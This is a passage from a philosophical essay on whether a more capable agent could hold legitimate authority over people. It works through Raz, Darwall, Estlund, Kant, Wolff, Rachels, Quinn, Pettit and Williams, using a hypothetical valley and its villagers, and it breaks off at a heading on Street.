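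The difference between expertise and authority also matters when morality leaves a choice open. Murphy's council could give drivers a duty to keep right by decree, because the community had agreed to obey it. A moral expert, asked beforehand which side people ought to drive on, could truthfully say only that neither is morally better. If the expert then ordered them to keep right, its moral knowledge would not explain why they had to.

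## Authority as a service to the one who obeys

Once a moral expert has ordered drivers to keep right, they avoid collisions more reliably by following the order than by guessing at each bend which way the next cart will go, even though the expert's moral knowledge may not explain why they must obey. Joseph Raz's *service conception* bases authority on this kind of help. He set it out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and revised it in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), where he asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's and admits that his answer relies on very few ideas. The theory doesn't require the authority to be divine, to have created its subjects or to have their consent. A superior agent could therefore have authority over the villagers without any of these, but only if it helped them in a particular way.

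### Raz's four conditions in the valley

McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, collects Raz's formulations. In slightly simpler words, they are:

- *Dependence thesis*: directives should rest on reasons that their subjects already have and that bear on what those subjects should do in the circumstances.
- *Normal justification thesis*: the normal way to show that someone has authority over a person is to show that she would probably comply better with the reasons she already has by treating the directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly.
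- *Pre-emption thesis*: a directive replaces at least some of the subject's other reasons and does not simply join them on the scales.
- *Independence condition*: the matter must be one where it is better to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself.

An order to stay out of the valley because the slope is unstable satisfies the dependence thesis, since the villagers already have reason to keep their families away from a landslide. An order based only on the agent's wish for an empty valley fails it, unless the villagers already had reason to care about that wish. The word "service" can be misleading, because people's reasons include their duties to others. If ploughing would foul the water of a town downstream, an authority could properly order the villagers out even though they would be worse off.

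The normal justification thesis compares two policies for the same person. A villager can inspect the slope herself each spring, or she can leave and return when the agent tells her to. If the agent's orders would keep her away on dangerous days more reliably than her own inspections would, she has the normal kind of reason to accept its authority about the slope. The result depends on her skill as well as the agent's. Raz denied that meeting the thesis is strictly necessary or sufficient for authority, though many in the debate treat it as sufficient.

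The independence condition protects choices that people have reason to make for themselves, even badly. The agent might be an excellent judge of which villagers would be happy together, but that alone would not entitle it to arrange their marriages. Landslides are different, since hardly anyone would rather make her own mistake about one than follow a correct warning. Philosophers disagree about whether the condition also protects moral decisions. Wolff would leave all of them to the person who has to act.

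### The arithmetic of pre-emption

A cautious villager who treats the agent's order as one weighty consideration, to be weighed with everything else she knows, may count the same reason twice. If the agent ordered her out because the slope is wet, she should not count the order and then count the wet slope again. She also risks losing most of the benefit of having an authority.

Suppose the agent gives her directives on 100 yes-or-no questions, and 90 of the directives are right. She forms her own view on each question and disagrees with the agent on 20. Because the questions are yes-or-no, either she or the agent is right in each disagreement, but not both. Five of the disagreements are about goats, which she has kept all her life.

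| | Decisions | Agent right | Villager right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| They disagree about goats | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| They disagree about something else | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 82 |

If she always obeys the agent, she gets 90 right. If she overrides it whenever they disagree, she loses the 14 disagreements in which it was right and gains the 6 in which she was, so her score falls to 82. She would have scored the same without the agent, because she now follows it only when it tells her to do what she already planned to do.

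She might compromise by overriding the agent only when she feels very sure. This helps if she is right in more than half of the disagreements where she feels that way. Otherwise she still loses on average by overriding it.

With goats, she is right in four of the five disagreements. If she overrides the agent only there, her score is 90 − 1 + 4 = 93, which is better than either of them scores alone. Raz can accept this exception, because obeying the agent about goats does not help her comply better with her reasons, so the normal way of establishing its authority fails there. But she needs some ground for expecting to do well with goats, such as a lifetime of keeping them, because anyone who sorts her past disagreements in enough ways will eventually find a group in which she was lucky.

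The scores also don't measure how bad each mistake is. If one of the agent's ten mistaken directives would kill somebody, and the villager can see that it would, the ninety correct ones are no reason to obey it.

### What an agent gains by being more capable

On Raz's theory, an agent that simply wants the valley empty has no authority to clear it, because its orders serve its own goal and don't help the villagers do anything they already had reason to do. Making the agent a thousand times more capable would not change this, and might make matters worse, since it would be better at persuading people to neglect their own reasons.

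An agent's goals can happen to coincide with other people's reasons, though. Suppose it wants clean water and orders the villagers to stop dumping waste in the river. They have a duty to the town downstream not to dump it. The order is based on the agent's own interests, contrary to the dependence thesis, but the villagers may still fulfil their duty more reliably by obeying. So a self-interested agent could apparently acquire some authority by luck. That authority would last only as long as the agent's goals coincided with the villagers' reasons, and the villagers would need some way to tell when they no longer did.

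Authority of this kind also varies from person to person. A newcomer who has never seen a mountain may do much better by obeying the agent about the slope, while a woman who has studied the slope for forty years may do worse. The same order could then bind him and not her, even if they are neighbors. This would be odd for a legal system, which is meant to bind everyone in its territory, but it is less odd for an agent whose authority rests only on the help it gives.

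The theory may allow more demanding orders than the word "service" suggests. If Bostrom is right that people have moral reason to respect cosmic norms, an agent that knew those norms could help people comply with them. If moral realism is true, an agent that knew what was right could help the villagers do it, even if they lost much of their harvest. They would then have good reason to follow its guidance, but the agent might still be only a very good adviser, without practical authority.

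### Darwall's pension adviser

Stephen Darwall argued that someone whose guidance would serve us better than our own judgment can tell us what we should do, but does not thereby gain the standing to demand obedience. In his example, which McBride quotes, he has prudential reasons to save for retirement and would act on them best by following a financial expert's directives, so the normal justification thesis seems to apply. If he spent the money on a boat instead, he would be foolish, but he would not have violated any right of the expert's to be obeyed.

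Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, thinks the missing element is a kind of reason he calls *second-personal*, which depends on what one person may demand of another. Suppose somebody is standing on your foot. You could get him to move by letting him see that it hurts, and your pain would be a reason for anybody who could relieve it. You could also demand that he get off. He can accept this demand as valid only if he accepts that you have the authority to make it and will have grounds for complaint if he stays. On Darwall's definition, one person has practical authority over another only if the second has a second-personal reason to comply with the first's valid demands and is answerable to the first for doing so.

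Darwall also imagines a man who scrupulously avoids treading on other people's feet. The man treats this rule as pre-emptive in Raz's sense, letting it exclude every competing consideration, but he denies that he is accountable to anyone, even God, for keeping it. He therefore follows the rule without accepting that anyone has authority over him. Darwall concludes that authority, valid demands, accountability and second-personal reasons all imply one another, and that we cannot derive any of them from premises that omit them all. Facts about how well a villager would do by obeying the agent involve none of them, so those facts alone cannot establish the agent's authority.

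If someone pays a villager to believe that the slope is safe, she has a reason to believe it, but the wrong kind of reason, because the payment has no bearing on whether the slope is safe. Darwall makes a similar complaint about Raz in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011). He argues that even if a villager would do better by treating the agent as an authority, this is the wrong kind of reason for thinking that it is one. Himma was attacking the same thesis when he denied that being smarter gives anyone a right to direct others. Darwall does agree with Raz that real authorities create pre-emptive reasons, but he explains differently why they do.

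Raz replied that the adviser has no practical authority, but that she is not a counterexample to the normal justification thesis either. She knows more about pension funds than Darwall does, but once she has named a fund, he can believe on her word that it is the one to choose, and he then knows what to do as well as she does. He would do no better by also treating her word as an order, so the thesis no longer applies. Raz takes her to be saying only that *if* Darwall invests in a fund, it should be this one. To tell him outright to invest, she would have to know about everything else he might do with the money.

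McBride finds two principles in this reply, and does not try to settle whether it succeeds:

1. The normal justification thesis fails on a particular matter once the instruction has left the two parties with equal knowledge about it.
2. The subject must be able to know that the alleged authority knows better.

Raz allows for orders that coordinate people or make a vague boundary precise, so a council can still give drivers a duty to keep right.

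This reply protects Raz's theory, but it also makes the theory much less useful to a superior agent. When the agent warns the villagers about the slope, they learn that the slope is dangerous, but the agent is only advising them. The same seems true when it tells them that farming the valley is wrong. It still has practical authority where its order itself changes what people ought to do. Suppose several villages share a mountain pass too narrow for two carts side by side, and the agent assigns each village a day. This takes little intelligence, and a respected innkeeper could do it just as well if everyone expected everyone else to follow her schedule.

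Darwall has a point even in the case of the pass. If a carter sets out on the wrong day and meets another cart halfway, the other carter has a complaint against him, but it is less clear that the innkeeper does. The schedule's usefulness explains why the villagers owe it to each other to follow it, but not why they would owe obedience to whoever drew it up. Raz granted that his account might leave something out, though he did not think adding second-personal reasons would improve it.

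*The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), a paper on law-making with generative AI, starts from Raz's view that an authority issues directives and claims legitimate authority in doing so. It takes him to be describing a single structure shared by parents, governments and experts, and adds that legal authority must come from the legal system's own norms. If that is right, a machine would not become a lawmaker merely by drafting better statutes than any parliament. Likewise, if a village adopted rules that the agent had written, any obedience the villagers owed would be to the village.

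### Estlund on experts and bosses

David Estlund is mainly interested in the authority of states. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), he accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others which ones those are. He calls it the *expert/boss fallacy* to infer that those people should be in charge: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" People sensibly trust their doctors, but a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* also denies that knowing better is enough to justify coercing someone to obey.

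Estlund asks us to suppose that one religion is true. If knowing better were enough for authority, its followers would be entitled to rule everybody else, including people who sincerely doubted it. Most of us reject this, even those who are confident of their own religion. Estlund thinks the obstacle is that the doubters do not believe the followers are experts, not exactly that they have not consented.

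He holds that a justification must be acceptable to all *qualified* points of view, so a single doubter can't always block a claim to authority. Some views are disqualified, such as the belief that one's own race has a right to rule the others, and objections that depend on them carry no weight. But a view can be qualified and still be false. So even if the pope has direct access to God's will, it doesn't follow that anyone may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

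A superior agent could fail this test even if it really were wiser than the villagers. A villager might suspect that it is lying, or think that wisdom about stars and slopes tells us little about justice. She would be neither mad nor vicious, and her doubt could count even if it were mistaken. The agent could probably win everyone over about the slope by predicting one landslide after another. Winning them over about right and wrong would be much harder, because people who disagree with the agent on those questions will also disagree about how good its record is.

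*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) makes a related argument about the normative constraints on an AI system, roughly the values and limits that govern what it does. If we were certain what we had most reason to do, that certainty would justify constraints that required it. Since we are not certain, the democratic proposal is to justify the constraints politically rather than theoretically, by giving everyone affected a say in them. Estlund could accept much of this, but it matters who is certain. The villagers would have no qualified objection left if they were all certain, but the machine's certainty alone gives them no more justification than they had before.

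Estlund thinks knowledge matters too, because if fairness were all that mattered, people could settle elections by tossing a coin. His model is a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is mistaken, partly because trials tend to reach the right verdict. He argues that democratic decisions bind people because democracy is more likely to reach the right decision than chance or any other method acceptable to all qualified points of view. A village assembly might therefore have authority over the valley even if it was right 70 times in 100 and the agent was right 90 times. The assembly would be wise to ask for the agent's advice, but it would still have the right to decide.

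One part of Estlund's theory is more helpful to a superior agent. Under his principle of *normative consent*, people can be under an authority they haven't consented to if it would have been wrong of them to refuse. Suppose a friend who has recently helped you a great deal badly needs you to work under her direction while she clears out her garage. If it would be wrong to refuse, Estlund thinks refusing doesn't release you from the obligation. Murphy held that people who unreasonably refuse to submit to God are not under God's authority, but Estlund's principle would put them under it if their refusal was morally wrong. An agent that had rebuilt the village after a flood might likewise have authority over the villagers for a week's urgent work, though it would not be entitled to force them to do it. Estlund also grants that when someone wrongly refuses to lend her car, nobody else may take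 it. If the valley belongs to the villagers, the agent should likewise not be allowed to take it, even if they are wrong to refuse.

*Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund's requirement fails to block every argument for *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know best. It offers a more modest objection, that the available options may depend on who decides. For example, the neighbours might share their pasture with a village that governs itself but not with one that takes orders from the agent. The villagers' second-best choice could then be better than the agent's best. *Political Authority and Expertise* points out that political questions are often so complex that nobody has robust enough expertise to settle them. This is a good reason to distrust human experts who want to rule, but a weaker reason to distrust an agent that does understand such questions.

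*Authority and Expertise* argues against rule by experts without relying on Estlund's requirement. It says that an expert's authority has to make up for some shortcoming in the subject, such as unreliable judgement, and that obeying must not expose the subject to much the same problem. The newcomer to the mountains would gain from obeying the agent because he judges slopes poorly, and he can obey a simple order to stay out without judging slopes at all. A gullible villager may need the agent's orders because she believes anyone who tells her the valley is safe. But obeying exposes her to much the same problem, because she will also believe anyone who tells her that the agent has changed its mind.

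## The case against handing over one's moral judgement

Some philosophers think that Raz's independence condition covers every moral decision. If they are right, then however wise a superior agent was, the villagers could never owe it *full deference*, a settled policy of doing whatever it says is right instead of what they judge to be right.

### Kant on giving oneself the law

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant distinguishes two kinds of "ought". "I ought not to lie if I want to keep my good name" applies only to people who care about their good name. The moral "I ought not to lie" applies even to someone who would suffer no disgrace by lying, and Kant calls this kind of demand a categorical imperative.

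Kant argues that another's will cannot be the source of an unconditional moral demand. Suppose villagers have no reason to stay out of a valley except that a more capable agent's law forbids them to enter. They then need some motive to obey, such as fear or hope of reward, and the law binds only those who have that motive. Kant concludes that only a law that comes from a person's own reason, and that she could will everyone to follow, can bind her unconditionally. He calls being governed by such a law *autonomy*, and being governed by a law from any other source *heteronomy*.

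Autonomy in Kant's sense means governing oneself by a moral law, not doing as one likes. That law is the same for every rational being, including the superior agent, though a perfectly good agent would follow it without feeling it as a duty. If the agent and the villagers both reason correctly about the valley, they reach the same answer, and villagers who act on it are following their own reasoning rather than obeying the agent.

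Kant objects to deriving morality from God's will. If people use their own idea of goodness to conclude that God is perfect, the derivation is circular. If they leave goodness out, their idea of God's will contains only a desire for glory and dominion, backed by frightening power, and Kant thinks a morality built on that would be the opposite of morality. He says people have to compare even "the holy one of the Gospel" with their own ideal of moral perfection before they can recognise him as holy.

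Kant also denies that greater ability brings greater standing. He holds that something else could take the place of skill, but that beings capable of morality have dignity, a worth that nothing else can replace. An agent a million times more skilled than the villagers would therefore have no more dignity than they have.

The arguments so far concern where moral law comes from. A villager could accept them and still ask a wiser agent how the law applies to her valley, then take its word. An objection to this kind of deference has to be about judgement, meaning the application of moral law to particular cases.

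### Wolff on taking responsibility

Wolff (1970), in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, a chapter of *In Defense of Anarchism*, offers such an objection. His target is the state, but his steps apply to anyone who gives orders:

1. People who can choose freely and reason about their choices are responsible for what they do.
2. They therefore have a duty to *take* responsibility, which means trying to find out what they ought to do.
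3. Taking responsibility includes making the final decision about what to do.
4. To obey is to do something because somebody said to, which leaves the final decision to that person.
5. So nobody can fulfil the duty to take responsibility and also accept a duty to obey.

Wolff says that for an autonomous person there is "no such thing, strictly speaking, as a command". Such a person on a sinking ship might do what the captain says, because everyone else is doing so and confusion would lead to deaths. But that person would do the same, for the same reasons, if a passenger had started shouting instructions and the others had followed her.

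Wolff allows people to learn about morality from others, but only as mathematicians learn from one another, by hearing an argument and seeing for themselves that it works. They may not simply believe what they are told, as people believe an explorer's reports of places they have never seen. This rule is stricter than mathematicians' own practice, since they often rely on theorems whose proofs they have never checked. It would also require people to ignore a superior agent's sound moral argument if it was too long for any of them to follow, even if the agent had been right about everything they could check.

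In *Notes on Anarchism II*, Vallicella raises a related difficulty about people who lack moral insight or whose passions often cloud it. Wolff's argument seems to imply that wise parents wrong a teenager if they order her to do something for her own good, and that she does wrong if she obeys because they are her parents. Wolff can partly answer this because he thinks children are responsible only as far as their reason has developed. A superior agent could not use this answer against adults, because Wolff's duty, like maturity in Swan's argument, depends on being able to reason, not on reasoning as well as someone else.

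Wolff's best point is that people cannot give up their responsibility, even though they can stop exercising it. A villager who burns down her neighbour's house on the agent's orders is still responsible for the fire. But it doesn't follow that she must rely on her own reasoning. A tired surgeon may act more responsibly by letting a colleague decide whether to operate. Wolff admits as much about his own doctor, whose treatment he commits himself to following, and he even wonders whether it is ever reasonable to keep all of one's autonomy in a world full of technical experts.

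This admission weakens step 5. If it can be responsible to leave one decision to a doctor, the duty to judge for oneself has exceptions, and a superior agent might qualify for many of them. But each exception rests on reasons, such as the surgeon's tiredness or the doctor's training, and those reasons can lapse. Someone who has promised to obey unconditionally can no longer respond when they lapse. Wolff's argument is therefore much stronger against unconditional obedience than against deference in general.

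### Rachels on worship

There could not be a God, Rachels argued in *God and Human Attitudes* (1971), because no being could deserve worship. With its assumptions spelled out, the argument is:

1. A being is God only if it is a fitting object of worship.
2. To worship a being is to accept that it has an unqualified claim on one's obedience.
3. A moral agent must act on her own best judgement whenever she can form one with reasonable confidence.
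4. Nobody can do both, so nobody should ever worship anything.
5. If nobody should ever worship a being, it is not a fitting object of worship.
6. Therefore no being is God.

In *God and Moral Autonomy*, a later version of the argument, Rachels defends the second premise by comparing worship to the investiture of a prince. The prince kneels, swears loyalty to the queen, and so takes on a role with duties attached. A worshipper likewise takes on the role of God's child, which governs the whole of her life. Rachels also thinks "God" is a title, like "king", and that giving a being this title means granting it unlimited authority. When Abraham bargains with God over Sodom, he lowers the number of righteous people needed to save the city from fifty to ten, but he apologises as he does it, calling himself "but dust and ashes". Rachels takes the apology to show that Abraham knew he was stepping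 out of his role.

The third premise is milder than Wolff's rule. Rachels lets people ask for moral advice, and even follow it blindly when they are ignorant, inexperienced or short of time. But he rules out following advice blindly as a general way of living, or setting aside a judgement one is reasonably sure of. He argues that even if God's only command were that people follow their consciences, a worshipper would still have committed herself to abandoning her conscience if God asked her to.

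One objection to the fifth premise is that someone can be worthy of something that they ought not to get. Mrs Brown may be worthy of a marriage proposal, even though nobody should propose to her because she is already married. Rachels answers that proposing to Mrs Brown would be fine in other circumstances, whereas if his argument is right, worship would not be fine in any circumstances.

He also considers the view that sin has corrupted people's consciences, so that they must trust God instead. To know that their consciences are corrupted, people would have to know that some act is right and that they fail to recognise this by conscience. Even if they learn everything about right and wrong from revelation, they still have to judge for themselves that whatever God requires is right. Likewise, the villagers could not defer fully to the agent without first making a moral judgement of their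 own.

Many believers would reject the second premise and say that they can worship God, with love, praise and trust, without promising unqualified obedience. That would answer the argument as it applies to God, but it would not help anyone who wanted the villagers to defer fully to a superior agent, because full deference requires unqualified obedience.

### Quinn's reply, and a being not known to be perfect

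Quinn (1975), in *Religious Obedience and Moral Autonomy*, rejected Rachels's argument as unsound. Roberts summarises the reply in *Essays in the Philosophy of Religion*, a review of Quinn's collected papers. Quinn first points out that God might issue no commands, or only commands that an autonomous person's conscience would approve. Rachels might object that checking God's commands against one's conscience is no way to worship. Quinn answers that this confuses a condition on *obeying* God with a condition on *believing* that a command is God's. For example, a soldier who would follow any order from her general can still check the signature to confirm that an order is the general's.

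Rachels might insist that God could command anything, including the surrender of one's autonomy. Quinn denies this, because God is by definition morally perfect. A believer who seems to hear a command to do wrong can therefore conclude either that it did not come from God or that she was mistaken about the act. Quinn thinks that even in the second case she acts autonomously, because she has judged, by her own standards, that God's view is better evidence than her first impression.

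Which option she should take depends on how sure she is of each belief. If a perfect being never commands anything wrong, then "a perfect being commanded this" and "this is wrong" cannot both be true, so her confidence in the two claims cannot add up to more than 100%. If she is 99% sure, after hearing the voice, that killing her son would be wrong, she can be at most 1% sure that a perfect being told her to do it. If a voice tells her to farm the valley and she is only 60% sure that farming it is wrong, she can be up to 40% sure that the command came from a perfect being.

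Kant thought that Abraham should have doubted the voice that told him to kill Isaac. As the Jewish Theological Seminary's *What Did Abraham Actually Know?* explains, Kant held that we know murder is wrong but can never be certain that we have heard or understood God correctly. Quinn was less sure that this reasoning always resolves such cases. According to Roberts, he argued in 1986 that a religious duty and a moral duty might conflict even if nothing could override either of them. But he also said that he, unlike Abraham, would always conclude that the command was not God's, and he wondered whether this was only because he came from "an incredulous culture".

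Quinn's reply succeeds against Rachels in the ideal case, where a villager *knows* that an agent never makes a moral mistake. Once the agent has spoken, her own best judgement is that the agent is right, so following it would not require her to abandon a judgement she still holds.

The reply is much weaker when nobody knows whether the agent is perfect. A perfect being issues no wrong commands, so a believer who checks whether a command came from God is also checking whether it is right. With an ordinary superior agent, the villagers could be certain that it ordered them to burn the house and still not know whether the order is monstrous. If they obey only after checking that as well, their obedience is conditional, and they have not accepted an unqualified claim on it. Rachels's argument is therefore stronger against superior agents in general than against the God he aimed it at.

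### A master who never interferes

An agent could accept all this, let the villagers disobey whenever they judge it wrong, and treat them kindly. The political philosopher Philip Pettit would still object if only its good will kept it from interfering. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considers a slave whose easy-going master never interferes with him. Nothing would protect the slave if the master's mood changed, so he has reason to watch that mood and flatter the master. In Pettit's view, free people can look one another in the eye without fear. He calls the slave's condition *domination* and thinks it makes people unfree.

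The superior agent dominates the villagers in this sense if it could flood the valley at will, even if it never gives them an order. By contrast, a retired judge with no power over anybody could have the villagers' complete trust on moral questions without dominating them. So Pettit's objection is to unchecked power, and it applies to deference only when the one deferred to has such power.

The villagers might still owe the agent obedience even though it dominates them. People who freely promised to obey an absolute ruler might have a duty to keep their word, at least until he ordered something wrong, even though the arrangement was bad. But domination casts doubt on whether such a promise is free. If the villagers accept the agent's authority while it holds back the flood, neither they nor the agent can be sure they would have accepted it otherwise. This is a serious problem for anyone who,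 like Murphy and Swan, bases authority on submission or covenant.

It is harder to say whether a benevolent agent *wrongs* the villagers just by being able to interfere. It may not have chosen to be strong, and a mountain that could bury the village does not wrong anyone. But unlike the mountain, the agent may be able to accept limits. It could give the villagers control of the floodgates, or make promises that an equally strong rival would enforce. If it could do this without giving up much and refuses, the villagers have a complaint, even though it has never harmed them.

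### Aristotle, Plato and Mill on rule by superiors

People have often claimed that greater ability entitles some to rule others. In the *Politics*, Aristotle held that some people are slaves by nature. He thought they could follow someone else's reasoning but could not deliberate for themselves, so they were better off with a master, as tame animals are better off in human care.

No people has ever fitted Aristotle's description of natural slaves as unable to deliberate, and his own remarks make it hard to believe. He concedes that nature often fails to give slaves and free people different bodies, and he later recommends offering slaves their freedom as a reward. Anyone who can work for years towards a promised freedom can deliberate. Some individuals can't, such as people with advanced dementia, and somebody else has to make decisions for them. But a guardian must decide for the patient's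 sake and owns neither the patient nor her labour. Aristotle admits that masters rule chiefly for their own benefit and help the slave only incidentally. So even if slaves had been unable to deliberate, that would not have justified enslaving them.

Plato makes a more attractive claim in the *Republic*, where Socrates says that it is better for everyone to be ruled by what is divine and wise, preferably from within, but from outside if their own reason is too weak. Plato was wrong to suppose that a city could breed and educate a class of people fit to rule without any check. He seems to have had doubts himself, since he forbade the rulers private property and wanted the citizens to believe a myth that the god had mixed gold into the rulers' souls and iron or bronze into the farmers'. If the wisdom were real, the villagers would have good reason to want its guidance, though Estlund would still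 ask what made its owner their boss. Plato himself regarded rule from outside as second best, and says that adults should rule children only until they have established a ruler in the child's own soul, and should then set the child free.

John Stuart Mill defended individual liberty in *On Liberty* (1859) but excluded children and what he called "backward states of society". He wrote that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed to improve them and actually did so. Until people could learn from free and equal discussion, he argued, the best they could hope for was to obey an Akbar or a Charlemagne. Mill had worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which governed much of India.

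The Mughal emperor Akbar, Mill's own example, built a hall where Muslim, Hindu, Jain, Christian and Zoroastrian scholars debated religion, which contradicts Mill's implication that Akbar's subjects were incapable of benefiting from discussion. Even if a society did lack this capacity, Mill's exception would allow despotic rule only if the ruler aimed to improve the society, and only until its people could learn from argument. An agent that simply wanted a valley emptied of people would not meet the first condition. Humans can already learn from argument, so the exception would not cover a superior agent, however much better it was at arguing.

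In each case the people who claimed superiority, or their allies, also judged the claim, and they usually gained from the answer. Rulers can even produce the evidence for their own superiority. Kant, in *What Is Enlightenment?*, describes guardians who make their "domestic cattle" stupid, keep them in leading-strings, and then warn them of the danger of walking alone. A master who forbids slaves to read can cite their ignorance as proof that they need him.

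A superior agent's claim could still be true, since the gap between it and us might be much wider than any gap between two humans. But the record is a reason to demand strong evidence from someone other than the claimant.

### Moral judgement that nobody uses

Kant also worries about people who choose to depend on others. They find it comfortable, he says, to have a book think for them, a pastor act as their conscience and a physician prescribe their diet. Over time they become unable to use their own understanding, because they have never tried. They would be unsure of jumping even "the narrowest ditch". In *On Liberty*, Mill similarly compares the moral powers to muscles, which strengthen only with use.

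Neither supports this with more than everyday observation, but if they are right, deference has a drawback that a villager would not notice at first. The woman who rightly overrode the agent about goats could do so because she had kept goats all her life. If she lets the agent make every decision about the goats for twenty years, she may lose the skill that let her judge when to overrule it. With goats, the worst result is probably a sick herd. If she stops judging right and wrong, she may be unable to tell when the agent has started giving her terrible orders, and her permission to disobey would then be of little use.

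An obvious objection is that people already defer to doctors and lawyers without becoming helpless. Ruloff's *Moral Autonomy and Unconditional Submission to God* (2025) reports a similar argument from Frederick Choo, who defends worship by comparing submission to God with deferring to experts and obeying legitimate institutions, which does not seem to deprive anyone of autonomy. Ruloff replies that such deference is always conditional. A patient told to stop smoking can ask why, and a defendant can ask the judge to justify the sentence, but a worshipper in Rachels's sense can't demand a justification before she obeys.

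Choo anticipates this objection and says that worshippers use their autonomy when they decide that God deserves their submission. Ruloff calls the answer "baffling", because his condition applies to each command and not just to the original decision. He seems right, since someone who carefully decides to submit still gives up judging the commands that follow.

Ruloff does exaggerate how much explaining experts do. An unconscious patient cannot ask her surgeon anything, and many conscious patients would not understand the answer. Second opinions, complaints procedures and the freedom to change doctors protect patients more than explanations do. Patients also defer on only a narrow range of questions. A man who takes his doctor's word about a drug still gets plenty of moral practice from deciding whether to visit his sick brother or tell his wife the truth, but a villager who deferred to the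 agent on all such decisions would get none.

The villagers might keep exercising their moral judgement by arguing about the agent's orders while obeying them. Kant thought that an officer on duty must carry out his orders and a citizen must pay his taxes, but that each should be free to criticise these demands in print. Staying out of the valley wrongs nobody, so the villagers could likewise comply while holding public meetings about whether the agent is right. This would not be enough if the agent ordered them to burn the house, since arguing afterwards would not help the neighbour.

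The villagers could also set a time limit on their deference. Kant allows a person to put off thinking for himself for a while, but not to renounce it for good, and he holds that no generation can bind its descendants to a doctrine they may not question. He says such a contract would be void even if parliaments and treaties confirmed it. The villagers might therefore agree to follow the agent's advice about the valley until the next harvest, but they could not bind their grandchildren to its moral judgement.

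## The case for standing by human interests and values

A villager who judges every question for herself might still conclude that the agent's plan for the valley is better than her own. She can keep her moral judgement and still not know whose interests to favour. Some philosophers think she may favour those of her own people, without claiming that they are wiser than the agent or matter more from an impartial point of view.

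### Williams's aliens

The best-known defence of this view is Bernard Williams's essay *The Human Prejudice*. Williams thought that there is no cosmic point of view, so human life is neither important nor trivial in cosmic terms. Human beings are important to us, and he found that unsurprising. When we hear that there are people in a burning building, the fact that they are human is reason enough to send help, and we don't first check how rational or self-aware each of them is.

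No other species on Earth can argue with us about our preference for our own species, so Williams imagines aliens who can. If they wanted to eat us, he thinks it would be crazy to debate their rights. His hard case is a species that is benevolent, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. These aliens have learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture is destabilising, so they propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans collaborate with them and others resist.

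The collaborators appeal to moral principles that any rational being could share. Williams replies that such principles might not settle how two very different species should live together, and that the best arrangement might be a non-aggression pact and life at a distance. If the principles do favour the aliens, the collaborators may have to accept even a decision that human prejudices are beyond reform and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. A collaborator who was reluctant to agree could not rule out that her reluctance was one more self-serving prejudice. Williams writes that the only question that then seems to be left is "Which side are you on?"

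The resisters appeal to loyalty to their species, much as a threatened minority appeals to loyalty to its culture. Williams considers this kind of loyalty an ethical idea that people already use. If he is right, the villagers could admit that the agent is kind and honest, and even that their own feuds and festivals unsettle the whole region, and still have an ethical reason to stay in the valley.

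### Singer's reply

Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher whom Williams was criticising, replied that we should ignore our tribal instincts and say "I'm on the side that does what is right" (quoted in Grau 2016, *A Sensible Speciesism?*). He thought it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge would ever decide that humanity had to go. But if that really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he would accept the verdict.

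A resister could give the same answer as Singer, since nobody wants to be on the side that does wrong. She differs from him in thinking that loyalty helps determine what is right. Singer's answer also gives the aliens no authority, since he would have to oppose them if they were wrong.

The bioethicist Julian Savulescu takes a middle position. He thinks self-interest could justify resisting even if morality did not, just as it might justify a soldier in deserting when his country requires him to die. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams was asking whether resistance could be *morally* justified. A more promising variant of Savulescu's position draws on the common belief that morality itself permits someone to refuse a great sacrifice, even if refusing makes the world worse. A woman who keeps both kidneys does no wrong, although donating one might save a stranger. The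 villagers might likewise be permitted to keep their homes even if the agent would make better use of the land. This permission would cover their lives and livelihoods much more easily than their feuds.

Singer and Williams also disagreed about the *impartial observer*, an imaginary being who takes in everyone's suffering equally and whose reactions are supposed to correct our biases. Williams thought that anyone who truly took in all that suffering would find it unendurable and want to annihilate the planet. Singer replied that the observer would take in everyone's happiness too, and that only an extreme pessimist would expect it to want the planet annihilated. Grau defends Williams by comparing the observer to Alyosha in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who would refuse to make everyone else happy if it meant torturing one child to death. This may show that humans cannot use the observer as a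 model. But a superior agent might be able to register all the world's suffering without breaking down, so the dispute does not show that its impartial judgement would be worthless.

### Whether loyalty to humanity is like racism

Singer and those who agree with him call the preference for humans *speciesism*, since favouring someone "because he's human" looks like favouring him "because he's white". Williams replied that racists have rarely treated race as a sufficient reason. When they have to justify themselves, they claim that other races are less intelligent or less moral, and those claims are false. People who favour humans do not usually rely on any such claim. It is hard to see how our literature and technology, which pigs lack, would explain why we eat pigs and not people.

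Savulescu thinks this difference is an accident, because there could be racists who felt no need to justify themselves. Grau points out that Williams never claimed the difference proved there was nothing wrong with the preference. So we need some other way to tell whether the comparison with racism is fair.

Savulescu also objects that species membership is arbitrary, since it depends on chromosomes or the capacity to interbreed. If we discovered that half our neighbours were made of silicon instead of carbon, we would probably not mind much. Grau answers that we care about the everyday idea of a human being, not the biologist's, and that the silicon neighbours would still fit it. This is a fair reply, but it makes the boundary of "us" less clear. If the silicon neighbours count because they have shared our lives, a machine that had lived in the village for generations might count too, and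 the villagers' loyalty would extend to it.

A better test is what people do out of loyalty to their group. Williams observes that many people approve of group loyalty in subordinate groups and oppose it in dominant ones, but he does not try to explain why. One explanation is that a majority that bans a minority's language takes far more from others than the minority does by keeping it alive. By this test, the villagers would be like racists if they enslaved a weaker people upstream because its members were not human, but not if they refused to let the agent empty their valley. Williams says that anyone who thought the arrival of aliens raised only the question of how *we* should treat *them* would have seriously underestimated the problem.

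### Street on evolution and value

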